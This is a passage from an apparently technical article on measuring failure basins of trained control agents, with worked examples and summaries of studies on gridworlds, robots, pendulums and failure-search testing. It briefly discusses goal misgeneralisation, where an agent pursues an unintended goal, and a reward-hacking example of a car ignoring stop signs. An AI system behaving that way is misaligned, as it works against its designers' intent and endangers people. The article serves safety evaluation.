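The method needs shocks that are rare enough for the system to settle between them, and a record long enough to contain many of them. In a simple forest model, the estimates were least reliable near the tipping points, where the researchers advise observing on the order of 100 shocks. Elsewhere, the estimates were more reliable even with fewer shocks. An ocean model needed about 1,000 shocks. The program leaves out segments that haven't settled before the next shock. This could hide an agent's failures, because a stuck robot wouldn't be counted if operators restarted it before the program could detect the loop.

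Deliberately disturbing an agent tests whether it recovers, and the result depends on the size and direction of the disturbance. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) points out that a well-chosen disturbance can upset a system that is rarely upset by random disturbances of the same size. Sampling all valid states can reveal failures that no one has encountered in use, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them.

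### Reweighting from one distribution to another

An evaluator who has already run the agent from starts drawn from one distribution, ν, can often estimate the share under another distribution, μ, without new runs. Each start s receives the weight w(s) = μ(s)/ν(s). With N starts,

unintended basin share under μ ≈ (1/N) Σₖ w(sₖ)u(sₖ),

where u is 1 if the run ends in an unintended regime and 0 otherwise. The weights correct for states that ν draws too often or too rarely.

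In the ten-state example, let ν be uniform and μ the deployment distribution. States 7, 8 and 9 each have probability 1/10 under ν and 1/300 under μ, so each has weight μ/ν = 1/30. About 30% of the runs started from ν end in the loop, and multiplying by the weight gives the correct share under μ, 0.3 × 1/30 = 0.01.

Going in the other direction is much less reliable. Each logged start in states 7 to 9 now has a weight of 30, and a log of 100 starts contains only one such start on average. The estimate is 0.3 with one such start, 0.6 with two, and 0 with none, which happens in about 37% of logs of this length.

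Reweighting fails where ν has no samples. Training resets in states 3 to 6 provide no information about states 7 to 9, so the formula gives 0 whatever the agent does there, and more runs from the same resets don't help. Van Kan and colleagues describe the same bias in natural records, where the estimate can't account for other basins if the observed shocks are too weak to carry the system into them.

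The evaluator can still bound the error. Let m be the total probability under μ of the states that have zero probability under ν. Apart from sampling error, the true share lies between the reweighted estimate and that estimate plus m, because anywhere from none to all of the missing states could lead to failure. If resets cover only states 3 to 6 and μ is uniform, the missing states are 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9. The estimate is then 0 and m is 0.6, so the bounds are 0 and 0.6, and the true share is 0.3.

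### When the deployment distribution is unknown

No one knows μ before an agent is deployed, and it changes afterwards as users find new tasks or move the shelves. Any single basin share depends on a guess about μ, and it therefore seems misleading to call it the probability of failure. An evaluator can report the share under several distributions instead of choosing one.

Climate researchers do something similar with future emissions. Möller, Högner and colleagues ran a model of four tipping elements under ten emission pathways and reported the risk for each pathway separately (*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, 2024). The median risk that at least one element tips by 2300 was below 1% for two of the pathways and 45% for the one that follows current policies until 2100. The pathways differ in future warming, not in the starting state, but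 the simulation can't determine which pathway to use, just as it can't determine which starting states to count.

Büttner and colleagues varied the size of the disturbance in a standard test grid. When they disturbed voltages by up to 10% and kept frequencies within limits they took from a European standard, even the least stable node recovered in about 98% of runs. When they disturbed only the voltage, basin stability did not begin to fall until the disturbances exceeded about 100% of the normal level. A grid operator can compare these sizes with the disturbances they expect.

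A range over several distributions also covers every mixture of them. If the true μ is a weighted average of the candidates, its unintended basin share is the same weighted average of their shares, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. For the four distributions in the table, the range is 0 to 0.4. Distributions that are not mixtures of these four can fall outside this range. For example, if operators always start the agent in state 9, the share is 1.

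If every plausible choice of μ gives a share below 0.01, the choice hardly matters. If the shares range from 0 to 0.4, the evaluator needs better information about how the agent will start. In the ten-state example, the evaluator only needs to find out how often the agent will start in states 7 to 9.

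## Basins measured in trained control agents

If an environment is small enough, an evaluator can run a trained agent from every possible start instead of sampling. Dash did this in small gridworlds and obtained exact basin shares for a uniform μ. Robots with dozens of state variables have far too many states for this, so researchers have measured other quantities, some of which are easy to mistake for basin shares.

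### Every start and every goal

Dash trained agents to reach any requested cell of a grid by moving one cell up, down, left or right at each step. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving at the requested cell and nothing otherwise. In the main setting, the grid has 8 × 8 cells, and the agent learns by *temporal-difference* updates, which adjust the estimated value of each state towards the estimate for the next state. The other four settings use a different learning rule, extra training on goals at the edge, a 12 × 12 grid, and a grid with walls and a narrow passage. For each setting, Dash trained 20 agents differing only in random seed.

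On the 8 × 8 grid, each agent is tested on 64 goals from 63 starts per goal, or 4,032 runs in total. A run succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 16 steps. In the main setting, the mean success rate was 0.44, and individual agents ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. Success during training predicted these differences poorly. The agent that scored 0.26 had succeeded in 41% of its training episodes, while the agent that scored 0.67 had succeeded in 39%.

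The goal's basin also covered about 0.44 of the grid on average. The unintended basin share was therefore about 0.56, and more time would have rescued very few of the failed runs. Dash describes the basins for each pairing of an agent and a goal with three numbers:

- The *goal-basin fraction* is the share of states that eventually lead to the goal.
- The *largest competing basin* is the largest share of states that lead to any one other attractor.
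- *Fragmentation* is 1 − Σ p_A², where p_A is the share of states in the basin of attractor A. This is the probability that two randomly drawn states lie in different basins.

In the ten-state example, the goal-basin fraction is 0.7, the largest competing basin is 0.3, and the fragmentation is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

Dash then sorted all 7,760 pairings from the five settings into four categories.

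| Category | Rule | Pairings | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | goal basin at least 0.75 | 1,351 (17.4%) | 0.944 |
| Competitor-dominated | largest competing basin at least 0.5 and larger than the goal's | 4,196 (54.1%) | 0.073 |
| Fragmented | neither of the above, fragmentation at least 0.3 | 1,905 (24.5%) | 0.244 |
| Contested | all others | 308 (4.0%) | 0.554 |

In more than half of the pairings, a single wrong attractor captured at least half of the grid. The percentages depend on the mix of settings, because the 12 × 12 grid has more goals and supplies 37% of the pairings. In the main setting alone, a competitor dominated 50.8% of pairings and the goal dominated 34.1%. On the 12 × 12 grid, a competitor dominated 64.9% and the goal 9.6%.

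The published fragmentation values don't match Dash's formula. The sum Σ p_A² can't exceed the largest share, so fragmentation must be at least 1 minus that share. In competitor-dominated pairings, the largest basin averages 0.733, so fragmentation should average at least 0.267, but Dash reports 0.195. Perhaps the program computed fragmentation from the failing states alone. The mismatch makes the boundary between "fragmented" and "contested" uncertain, but it doesn't affect the 54.1% and 17.4% figures, because the first two categories depend only on basin sizes.

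These agents were also weak. Each trained for only 500 episodes, with one round of network updates after each episode. Longer training might shrink the competing basins considerably, so the 54.1% is not an estimate for trained agents in general. The large differences between seeds are probably more relevant to other agents, because they show that an evaluator can't assume that two agents from the same training procedure have similar basins.

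### Checking only the cells next to the goal

Dash also tested a measurement that needs much less computation, *local goal support*, which is the fraction of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the agent steps directly into the goal. A goal has between two neighbours (in a corner) and four (in the middle of the grid), so computing it takes at most four queries to the policy.

If local goal support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell. Suppose that a run from another cell does reach the goal g, and first arrives at step t. The previous state, s_{t−1}, is not g, and it must be a neighbour of g because the agent moves one cell at a time. The policy therefore steps from a neighbour into the goal, so local goal support can't be zero. The proof works for any time limit. It also extends to other deterministic environments if "neighbour" means any state from which some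 action leads directly to the goal.

A goal counts as failing if the agent reaches it from fewer than a quarter of starts. In the main setting, about 52% of goals failed, but only 17% of those had zero support. Dash therefore also tried a looser rule, which predicts failure whenever support is 0.5 or less. Of the goals this rule flagged, 92.1% failed (its *precision*), and it flagged 92.9% of all failing goals (its *recall*). The looser rule has no proof, but it worked almost as well in the other four settings.

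High support doesn't guarantee a large basin. In the ten-state example, suppose states 1 and 5 are the goal's only neighbours. Both lead into the goal, so support is 1, but the loop still captures 30% of the states. In the main setting, Dash found 34 goals away from the edges whose neighbours all led into the goal, yet the agents reached these goals from only 59% of starts on average. Local goal support is therefore useful for finding goals that an agent will rarely reach, but an evaluator still has to follow runs from further away to measure the failure basin.

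### Scores from where runs end

Nasir and Zenati turn their map of where simulated runs end into a score for unintended attractors. They stop every run after a fixed number of steps, count the runs that end in each cell of a grid, and use these counts, h, as follows:

1. Find h_goal, the highest count in any cell of the goal region.
2. Find the local peaks outside the goal region whose count is at least a chosen fraction of h_goal.
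3. Add up the counts at these peaks and divide by h_goal.

They call the result *Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength*. A peak can also occur on a busy route to the goal, where many runs were when the simulation stopped. They therefore define a second, temporally aware score, which multiplies each peak's count by the fraction of new runs started from that peak that fail to reach the goal.

The difference matters in their U-shaped trap, a gridworld where the direct route to the goal leads into a dead end. After 750 training episodes, both scores were 1.9835, so none of the peaks led to the goal. After 1,200 episodes, the first score was still 1.2258, but the second had fallen to 0.0727. About 94% of the first score came from places the agent was only passing through.

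Both scores compare the heights of peaks and ignore how many runs end in each region as a whole, so neither is a basin share. Suppose 60 of 100 runs reach the goal region and the other 40 get stuck in one cell. If the successful runs spread evenly over six cells, h_goal is 10 and the score is 40/10 = 4, but if they all end in the same cell, h_goal is 60 and the score is 40/60 = 0.67. The unintended basin share is 0.4 in both cases. If the 40 failed runs were instead spread thinly around a long loop, it's possible that none of the loop's cells would count as a peak, and the score would then be 0.

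Nasir and Zenati analysed ready-made policies for several standard control tasks. The policies for a pendulum and for a car in a valley scored 0, but the policy for a simulated lunar lander scored 3.9038 on both measures. They call the lander policy "demonstrably unsafe". Its score shows strong concentrations of runs outside the landing area, but it doesn't mean that failure is four times as common as success.

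The lander's state has eight variables: its horizontal and vertical position, the two corresponding speeds, its angle, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. Nasir and Zenati varied only the position and set the other six to zero. This is reasonable for a lander that starts level and motionless, much as single-node basin stability is reasonable for a fault at one node of a power grid. However, these starts form a slice with no volume in the full state space, so the results from them don't determine the size of any basin there. If the lander crashed whenever it started at a tilt of more than 30 degrees, the slice would contain none of these failures, however much of the state space they filled. A policy could also fail everywhere on the slice but recover from almost every start with some speed or tilt.

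The slice also makes the test for persistence harder to interpret. A peak gives the lander's position but not its speed or angle, so whoever restarts the lander there has to assume values for both. The new run may then behave differently from the runs that produced the peak.

### Compressing a robot's state to two numbers

A grid with ten cells per variable has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10⁶⁷ cells in 67 dimensions. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, in *MORALS*, avoid the larger grid by assuming that a controlled robot uses only a small part of its state space. A walking robot, for example, behaves in some ways like an upside-down pendulum. They look for a *region of attraction*, a set of states around an attractor that all lead to it and therefore lie in its basin. Their method has four steps:

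1. Record runs of the robot and train an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that compress each state to two numbers and reconstruct the state from them. A third network learns to predict how the compressed state moves.
2. Divide the space of compressed states, called the *latent space*, into cells. Use the third network to move the corners of each cell forward, and draw an arrow to every cell within a safety margin of where the corners end up.
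3. Merge cells that can reach one another by following arrows. A merged group from which no arrow leads to another group is an attractor.
4. Mark the attractors where successful runs ended. Cells that lead only to these form the success region, and cells that could lead to either outcome remain undecided.

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid trying to stand up and on recordings of a real three-fingered hand pushing a cube. Both used controllers trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested harder versions, in which the humanoid could not move as fast and the hand had to lift the cube. Precision here is the share of starts in the estimated success region that succeed, and recall is the share of all successful starts that fall in that region.

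| Task | State variables | Training runs | Controller succeeds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stands up | 67 | 1,000 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Hand pushes cube | 96 | 3,072 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |
| Humanoid, limited speed | 67 | 1,000 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% |
| Hand lifts cube | 54 | 1,915 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% |

Each run supplied many training examples, each a pair of a state and a later state from that run. There were 326,384 pairs for the humanoid and 460,806 for the hand that pushes the cube.

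The precision and recall figures look better than they are because the controllers already succeed most of the time. A program that predicted success for every start would have 100% recall and precision equal to the controller's success rate. If the lifting hand succeeds 65% of the time, the top of the stated range, such a program would match the last row of the table.

Another of the researchers' experiments shows how poorly the humanoid map predicts failure. When they compressed the humanoid's state to three numbers instead of two, the method put every valid state in the success region. Recall rose to 100%, and the *F-score* (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 91% to 94%, although the map no longer predicted any failures. Its precision of 89% must then be the controller's success rate on the test runs, so out of 1,000 starts, about 890 would succeed and 110 would fail.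 The two-number map has 91% recall, so its success region contains about 810 of the successful starts. Its precision is also 91%, so the region must also contain about 80 of the failing starts. The map therefore identifies only about 30 of the 110 failures.

Its estimate of the basin share is still correct. The region contains 810 + 80 = 890 starts, the same number that actually succeed, because the wrongly included starts and the wrongly excluded ones cancel out. In general, the estimated share of successful starts is the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision. For the hand that pushes the cube, recall is 0.97 and precision is 0.90, so the map overstates the success share by about 8%.

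The cancellation depends on the safety margin in step 2. When Vieira and colleagues doubled it for the humanoid, precision stayed about the same at 92%, but recall fell to 56%. The estimated success share would fall from 0.89 to about 0.54, even though the robot and its controller were the same.

An evaluator who only wants the share of successful runs can get it without the map by counting successes among 1,000 runs, with a standard error of about 0.01. The map is more useful for predicting the outcome of a new start without running it, or for deciding when to switch to another controller. The recordings must include starts near the boundary between success and failure, because otherwise the method finds only one attractor. Vieira and colleagues restarted every training attempt that found fewer than two attractors, so the method can't be used in this form to test whether a failure basin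 exists.

In *V-MORALS*, Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to camera images. A single image doesn't show how fast the robot is moving, so their autoencoder compresses a short sequence of images. With three latent dimensions, they obtained 100% precision and 73% recall for the humanoid. By the same ratio, the estimated region would understate the success share by about 27%. Adding noise to the images reduced the F-score from 0.84 to 0.30.

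### Regions that leave out part of the basin

Direct sampling is still practical for systems with few variables. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two learned policies for balancing a pendulum on a cart, a system with four state variables. One policy had trained on a simplified linear model and the other on a more realistic model of the laboratory equipment. On the realistic model, the second policy balanced the pendulum from a much larger region of starting states.

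The researchers first drew 5,000 starts uniformly, then drew more around the starts that had succeeded, widening the search until they had 80,979. This is a sensible way to find the edge of a basin, but the success rate among all these starts would overstate the basin share, because most of the later starts were close to earlier successes. Reweighting could correct this if the researchers knew how likely their procedure was to draw each start.

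Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, trained a neural network to describe the region of attraction. Their controllers are hand-designed, so the study tests the measuring method rather than a learned agent. The controllers steer a one-wheeled vehicle along a circle or a wave-shaped path, and a quadrotor around a vertical circle. A starting state belongs to the region if the vehicle reaches the path from there and stays within set limits, including limits that keep it away from states where the controller's formula breaks down.

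To check the learned regions, the researchers simulated 50,000 starts per task, spread evenly over a box of possible states.

| Task | Starts that succeed in simulation | Share of these in the learned region | Learned region as a share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a circle | 84.8% | 72.0% | 61% |
| Vehicle on a wave | 95.0% | 83.4% | 79% |
| Quadrotor | 56.2% | 19.1% | 11% |

The learned regions are deliberately cautious, and none contained any of the 50,000 starts that failed. The researchers then drew a million new starts for each task and found only one unsafe start in the combined regions from four training runs. They concluded with 99.9999% confidence that, leaving aside errors in the simulation, unsafe starts in these combined regions make up at most 0.0017% of the box.

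This accuracy applies only to starts inside the region. Starts outside it may succeed or fail, so an evaluator can't count them all as part of the failure basin. Doing so for the quadrotor would give an unintended basin share of 0.89, whereas the simulated share is 0.44. A cautious region is the right tool for deciding whether it is safe to switch on a controller in a given state, but simulating the 50,000 starts is a simpler and much more accurate way to estimate the share.

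### Failing to reach a goal and pursuing another one

These studies show that a controller can have large failure basins, and that researchers can measure them exactly in a small gridworld and by sampling in systems with a few variables. For the humanoid and the hand, researchers have measured success rates and drawn approximate maps. In every case, they counted a run as a failure whenever the agent didn't reach the intended goal or stay within its limits, so an agent that keeps bumping into a wall gets the same label as one that efficiently reaches the wrong place.

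In the second kind of failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. This is often more worrying because the agent uses its abilities for something its designers didn't want. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how training can produce it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their environments, a mouse receives a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

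The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner, then tested the agents on 256 such mazes. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on randomly generated mazes, did poorly unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. These agents would have earned high reward if the goal had been the corner, which is evidence that they were heading there and were not just lost.

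For one maze layout, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped the average reward for 122 positions of the cheese. Each point on the map is a different maze with the same starting position for the mouse, so the map doesn't show basins, though it resembles a picture of them. It shows where the agent finds the cheese, but not where the agent ends up when it doesn't. No published study appears to have measured the basins of an agent that pursues an unintended goal.

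This measurement seems feasible in these mazes. An evaluator could treat the cheese's position as part of the state, start the mouse in every free cell for each position, and record whether it ends at the cheese, in the corner or somewhere else. This would separate the basin of the suspected wrong goal from the basins of ordinary failures.

A large basin around the corner still wouldn't prove that the agent was trying to reach the corner, because an agent that always moves up and left would get stuck there too. The same study has another environment that allows a better test, where the cheese usually lies on a dish during training and the suspected wrong goal is to reach the dish. The evaluator can move the dish and check whether the attractor moves with it. If it does, and the mouse finds its way around walls to get there, pursuit of the dish explains the behaviour much better than a fault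 in steering. If the attractor stays where it was, the agent is probably just stuck.

For either test, μ would have to cover mazes as well as starting cells, because an agent that always goes to the corner can fail only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

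## Comparison with average reward and worst-case testing

Evaluators usually judge a trained agent by its average reward over many runs, or they search for the starting states and disturbances that make it perform worst. The unintended basin share is worth measuring only if it provides information that these two methods miss.

### Average reward as a sum over basins

Let r(s) be the reward the agent earns per step in state s. Suppose a run enters attractor A after k steps, and A is a cycle of L states. As the run gets longer, the k transient steps become a negligible part of it, and the mean reward per step approaches the mean over the cycle,

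r̄(A) = (1/L) Σ r(s), summed over the states s in A.

Every start in the basin of A leads to the same cycle and therefore has the same long-run mean. Averaging over starts drawn from μ gives

long-run mean reward = Σ_A S(A) r̄(A),

where S(A) is the basin stability of A. In the ten-state example, let the agent earn 1 per step at the goal, 1 in state 7 and 0.8 in state 8. The loop's mean is then 0.9, and the overall mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.

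The formula applies only to runs long enough for the transient not to matter. Training usually maximises *discounted* reward, in which a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Nasir and Zenati used γ = 0.99 for their gridworld agents, which gives the first 69 steps half of the total weight. Rewards earned on the way to an attractor can therefore matter as much as those earned after the agent reaches it.

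Each term of the sum is a share multiplied by a reward, so basins of very different sizes can produce the same mean. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, every failure earns 1 − d, and failures have a total share p. The mean is then 1 − pd. A mean of 0.97 could come from a failure share of 0.3 with a loss d of 0.1, a share of 0.03 with a loss of 1, or a share of 0.01 with a loss of 3.

An unintended behaviour can receive more reward than the intended one. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, gives the example of a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign and gets a higher reward because it arrives sooner. If the car settles into driving that way, enlarging the basin of this behaviour raises the average reward.

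Agents that earn more reward are often safer, but the relationship is loose. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. at four stages of training. The correlation between an agent's mean reward and how often it failed safety tests was −0.7, so a linear fit on reward would explain about half of the variation in failures. The researchers suspected that the penalty for losing a life, though large, was too small to make their least safe agent play safely.

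For many tasks, though, the average reward is already a basin share, so relabelling it as basin stability adds no information. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the starts come from the same μ, the mean reward per run is the success rate, which is the probability that a run starts in the goal's basin and reaches the goal before the time limit. In Dash's gridworlds, for example, the success rate was almost the same as the goal's basin share.

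Measuring the basins adds a breakdown of the failures. Two robots might each reach the loading bay in 90% of runs, but in the other 10%, one parks in an empty corner while the other drives back and forth across the exit. The second robot is much more dangerous, even though their success rates are identical. The breakdown also helps with repairs, since a single large failure basin may have one cause, while a hundred small ones probably have several.

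### Three agents with different rankings

Consider three agents that each have ten equally likely starting states and earn more reward the closer they are to the loading bay.

- Agent A is the one above. It reaches the bay from seven states and earns 1 per step there. From the other three it circles close to the bay, earning 0.9 on average but never delivering anything.
- Agent B reaches the bay from every state but parks slightly off-centre, so it earns 0.97.
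- Agent C reaches the bay and earns 1 from nine states. In the tenth it stands still forever and earns 0.

| Agent | Mean reward | Mean reward from the worst start | Unintended basin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Average reward does not distinguish A from B, although A fails to deliver in three runs out of ten and B always delivers. B ranks first in the other two columns, but the order of A and C differs between them. A ranks above C on the worst start because A still earns 0.9 by circling near the bay, while C earns 0 by standing still. C has the better basin share because it fails from only one state, compared with three for A.

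The choice between A and C depends on whether the reward measures what the operator cares about. If only deliveries matter, circling near the bay is as useless as standing still, and C is the better agent. If the robot's distance from the bay is what matters, A loses very little when it fails, so its larger failure basin is a minor problem.

The result from the worst start also doesn't reflect how common a failure is. If A circled from all ten states, its worst result would still be 0.9, and A would still rank above C. If C had a million states and got stuck in only one of them, its worst result would still be 0.

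### The smallest disturbance that leaves the basin

One worst-case measure is the size of the smallest disturbance that permanently moves a system out of its desired attractor. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) call this the *minimal critical shock* in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*. They define it as the shortest distance from the attractor to a state outside its basin, counting only states with non-zero probability density under μ. They define basin stability under the same μ, so both measures cover the same possible disturbances, but only basin stability depends on how likely each one is.

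In the ten-state example, let the size of a disturbance be the number of places it moves the agent. Agent A, resting at state 0, recovers from a shift of up to six places and fails after a shift of seven. Suppose agent C gets stuck in state 1. A shift of one place then makes it fail, although its failure basin is only a third the size of A's. Unlike A, C recovers from a shift of nine places. An operator who expects only small disturbances should prefer A.

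Finding the minimal shock is an optimisation problem. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, solve it in two stages:

1. Draw random disturbances up to some maximum size. Whenever one is fatal, meaning that the system doesn't return, reduce the maximum to its size and continue drawing.
2. Start from the smallest fatal disturbance found. Keep its size fixed and turn it in the direction that the system amplifies most over a short time. Then make it slightly smaller and repeat, until it is no longer fatal.

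The second stage can stop at a fatal disturbance that is smaller than its neighbours but not the smallest overall, so the researchers repeat the search from several starting points. Even then, the search gives only an upper limit on the minimal shock. If it finds a fatal disturbance of size 3, the minimal shock is at most 3 but could be smaller.

Halekotte and Feudel applied the method to a model of the power grid of Great Britain with 120 nodes and 165 lines, using the swing equation. They disturbed only the frequencies, because a single distance covering both phases and frequencies would mix different units. The smallest fatal disturbance they found slows seven nodes in the far north, which are connected to the rest of the grid by one line, and speeds up nodes in the north-west. Five of the seven northern nodes are consumers, so the line already carries a heavy load before the disturbance.

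Single-node basin stability disturbs one node at a time, so it would never include this disturbance. Random disturbances of all 120 nodes could include it, but they would rarely combine the pushes this way. The direction of the minimal shock is therefore useful in itself, because it shows a specific weakness that an engineer can fix. For an agent, that weakness might be a particular combination of position, speed and memory.

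The size of the minimal shock is harder to interpret. It depends on how the evaluator measures distance, for example how many metres of displacement count as equal to one metre per second of speed. It also doesn't determine the volume of the basin. In high dimensions, a basin can have a very large volume even when the minimal shock is small.

### Searching for failing starts

Another worst-case method looks for any start from which the agent fails, whether or not it is close to normal operation. Such starts are hard to find for good agents because they rarely fail. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) compared several search methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and making a humanoid walk. They selected agents that failed between 1 and 499 times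 in 100,000 random starts. They also fixed the random seed for every run, so each start had a single outcome.

The paper's own method, Prior Random Testing, spreads the starting states widely but first tries the values likely to be hardest. For the cart and pole, these are the edges of the allowed range, where the cart is far from the centre and already moving. MDPFuzz, an older tool, uses reward to decide which earlier starting states to vary, assuming that low reward is a sign of nearby failures. The last three columns of the table give the average number of tests, over 20 repetitions, that each method needed to find its first failure.

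| Task | Failures in 100,000 random starts | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Car in valley | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

On the cart and pole, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing, because every successful run there earns exactly 500 and so reward can't show whether a start was close to failing. For the spacecraft, some successful starts in the middle of the range earn little reward and draw the search away from the real failures. In the valley, the failures lie inside a region of low reward, and MDPFuzz found one after only 96 tests. These results suggest that an evaluator should check how reward varies among successful runs before using reward to guide a search.

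The table also shows why search results can't replace a basin share. In random testing, the average wait for a failure is 1 divided by the failure rate. For the cart and pole, a rate of 226 in 100,000 implies an average wait of about 442 tests, close to the measured 492. Prior Random Testing took an average of 63 tests, which would imply a failure rate of 1.6%, seven times the true rate. A good search finds failures quickly because it doesn't draw starts in proportion to their probability.

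The same problem affects tests that deliberately put the agent in danger. Tappler and colleagues first searched each level of the game for a successful route and recorded the points where a wrong move would make failure unavoidable. They then handed control to the agent at those points. One agent failed in about 38% of these tests and another in about 10%. These rates are good evidence about which agent handles danger better, but each agent's overall failure rate also depends on how often it gets into such danger by itself.

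Newer methods save simulation time by searching for failures in a learned model of the task. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode unfolds, on the log of an agent's training. It uses this model to predict many episodes from each candidate start and estimate how likely the agent is to fail, then runs only the most promising candidates in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the best searches using the world model found 29% more new failures than the best alternative on a parking task, 22% more on a humanoid and 79% more on a self-driving car.

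Xu and colleagues also found that failures recorded during training can be out of date, because the agent may have improved since. When they reran 4,547 parking episodes with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 successes became failures, lowering the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. A failure basin is a property of one finished policy, so an evaluator who counts failures from the training log measures a mixture of earlier versions of the agent.

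### Regions with a proof of success

A search can prove that an agent sometimes fails, but not that it never does. For a proof of success, control engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V, which works like the height of a landscape with the goal at its lowest point. V has to satisfy three conditions in some region X around the goal:

- V is 0 at the goal.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls at every step, so V(f(s)) < V(s) for every state s except the goal.

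These conditions alone don't make X part of the goal's basin, because a run could step out of X into states where V rises. Engineers therefore find c*, the smallest value of V among the states outside X that a run could reach from X in one step. They keep only the states in X where V is below some c < c*, and call this smaller region a *certified region*. V falls from any state in the region, so the next state also has V below c and must be in X. The run therefore stays in the region while V keeps falling, and it converges to the goal.

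For example, let the state be a number x and let f(x) = x³. Every start with |x| < 1 converges to the goal at 0, and every start with |x| > 1 diverges. Take V(x) = x². Since x⁶ is smaller than x² whenever 0 < |x| < 1, V falls throughout the basin. But if an engineer checks only the states from −0.5 to 0.5, the certified region is at most that interval, which is half the length of the basin. With starts drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, the certificate guarantees that at least a quarter of them reach the goal, but half actually do.

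The probability that a start drawn from μ lies in the certified region is a lower bound on the goal's basin stability, and one minus that probability is an upper bound on the unintended basin share. If the certified region contains every start that can occur under μ, the unintended basin share is 0. Random sampling cannot establish this for a continuous state space, because failing starts could lie between the samples.

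For learned controllers, the hard step is proving that V falls everywhere in X. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train one network as the controller and another as V. They choose network designs for V that automatically satisfy the first two conditions. They then divide X into cells and use an optimisation program to calculate an upper limit on the change in V per step for each cell. If this limit is negative, V falls everywhere in the cell, including at points no one has simulated.

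The researchers tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. Training covered a square of states with an area of 576. With the most successful design for V, the certified region had an average area of 132, or 23% of the square. They then checked states further out, one ring at a time, without retraining either network, and the average certified area grew to 821, about six times as large. The controller and its basin did not change, so the increase came entirely from checking more states.

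The area also depends on the design of V. With the least successful design, it averaged only 25 before the extra checking. Each design has its own trained controller, so some of the difference may come from better controllers. All the results exclude a small neighbourhood of the goal, where V changes too little for a reliable numerical check, so the proof covers the approach to the goal only up to that neighbourhood.

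Other recent studies also show how much a certified region can differ from the basin. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes a controller that keeps an iron ball floating at a set height. Its 2026 results indicate that the controller works from a larger region than the guaranteed one. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) obtained regions between 5 and 150,000 times larger than those from earlier training methods. Both the controllers and the proofs had changed, so it is unclear how much of the increase reflects larger basins.

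The number of variables still seriously limits verification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that many earlier verification methods work poorly on higher-dimensional neural systems. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) covers one of the larger examples, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, and proves that the controller draws neighbouring runs together throughout a region. Some simulated runs left this region and the controller brought them back, but the proof doesn't cover behaviour outside it. Ten variables is far fewer than the 47 that define a starting state of the humanoid Lin and colleagues tested.

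### A pendulum with a tolerance of 3 × 10⁻⁸

Nasir and Zenati calculated a different kind of guarantee for their pendulum policy. It uses the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, σ, which measures how quickly two neighbouring runs move apart. Despite the name, it has no direct connection with a Lyapunov function. If σ_max is the highest rate in a region, two runs that start a distance δ apart in that region are at most

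δ × exp(σ_max T)

apart after T steps. To keep them within a distance ε, it is enough that δ < ε × exp(−σ_max T).

In the region within 1.6 units of the upright position, the researchers found σ_max ≈ 0.7158 for T = 20. With ε = 0.05, the tolerance is

0.05 × exp(−0.7158 × 20) = 0.05 × exp(−14.3) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

The guarantee therefore does not cover disturbances larger than 3 × 10⁻⁸ units. Yet the same policy brought the pendulum upright from the whole range of starts that Nasir and Zenati simulated, so 3 × 10⁻⁸ underestimates the size of the basin by a factor of at least tens of millions.

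The guarantee is so narrow partly because the formula applies the highest separation rate in the region to every pair of runs. This rate compounds exponentially, multiplying the distance between two runs by about 1.6 million over 20 steps. The guarantee also limits only the distance between runs, while basin stability depends on where they end up. Two runs can separate for 20 steps and both reach the goal later, or stay close together and fall into the same trap.

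### Random disturbances and deliberate attacks

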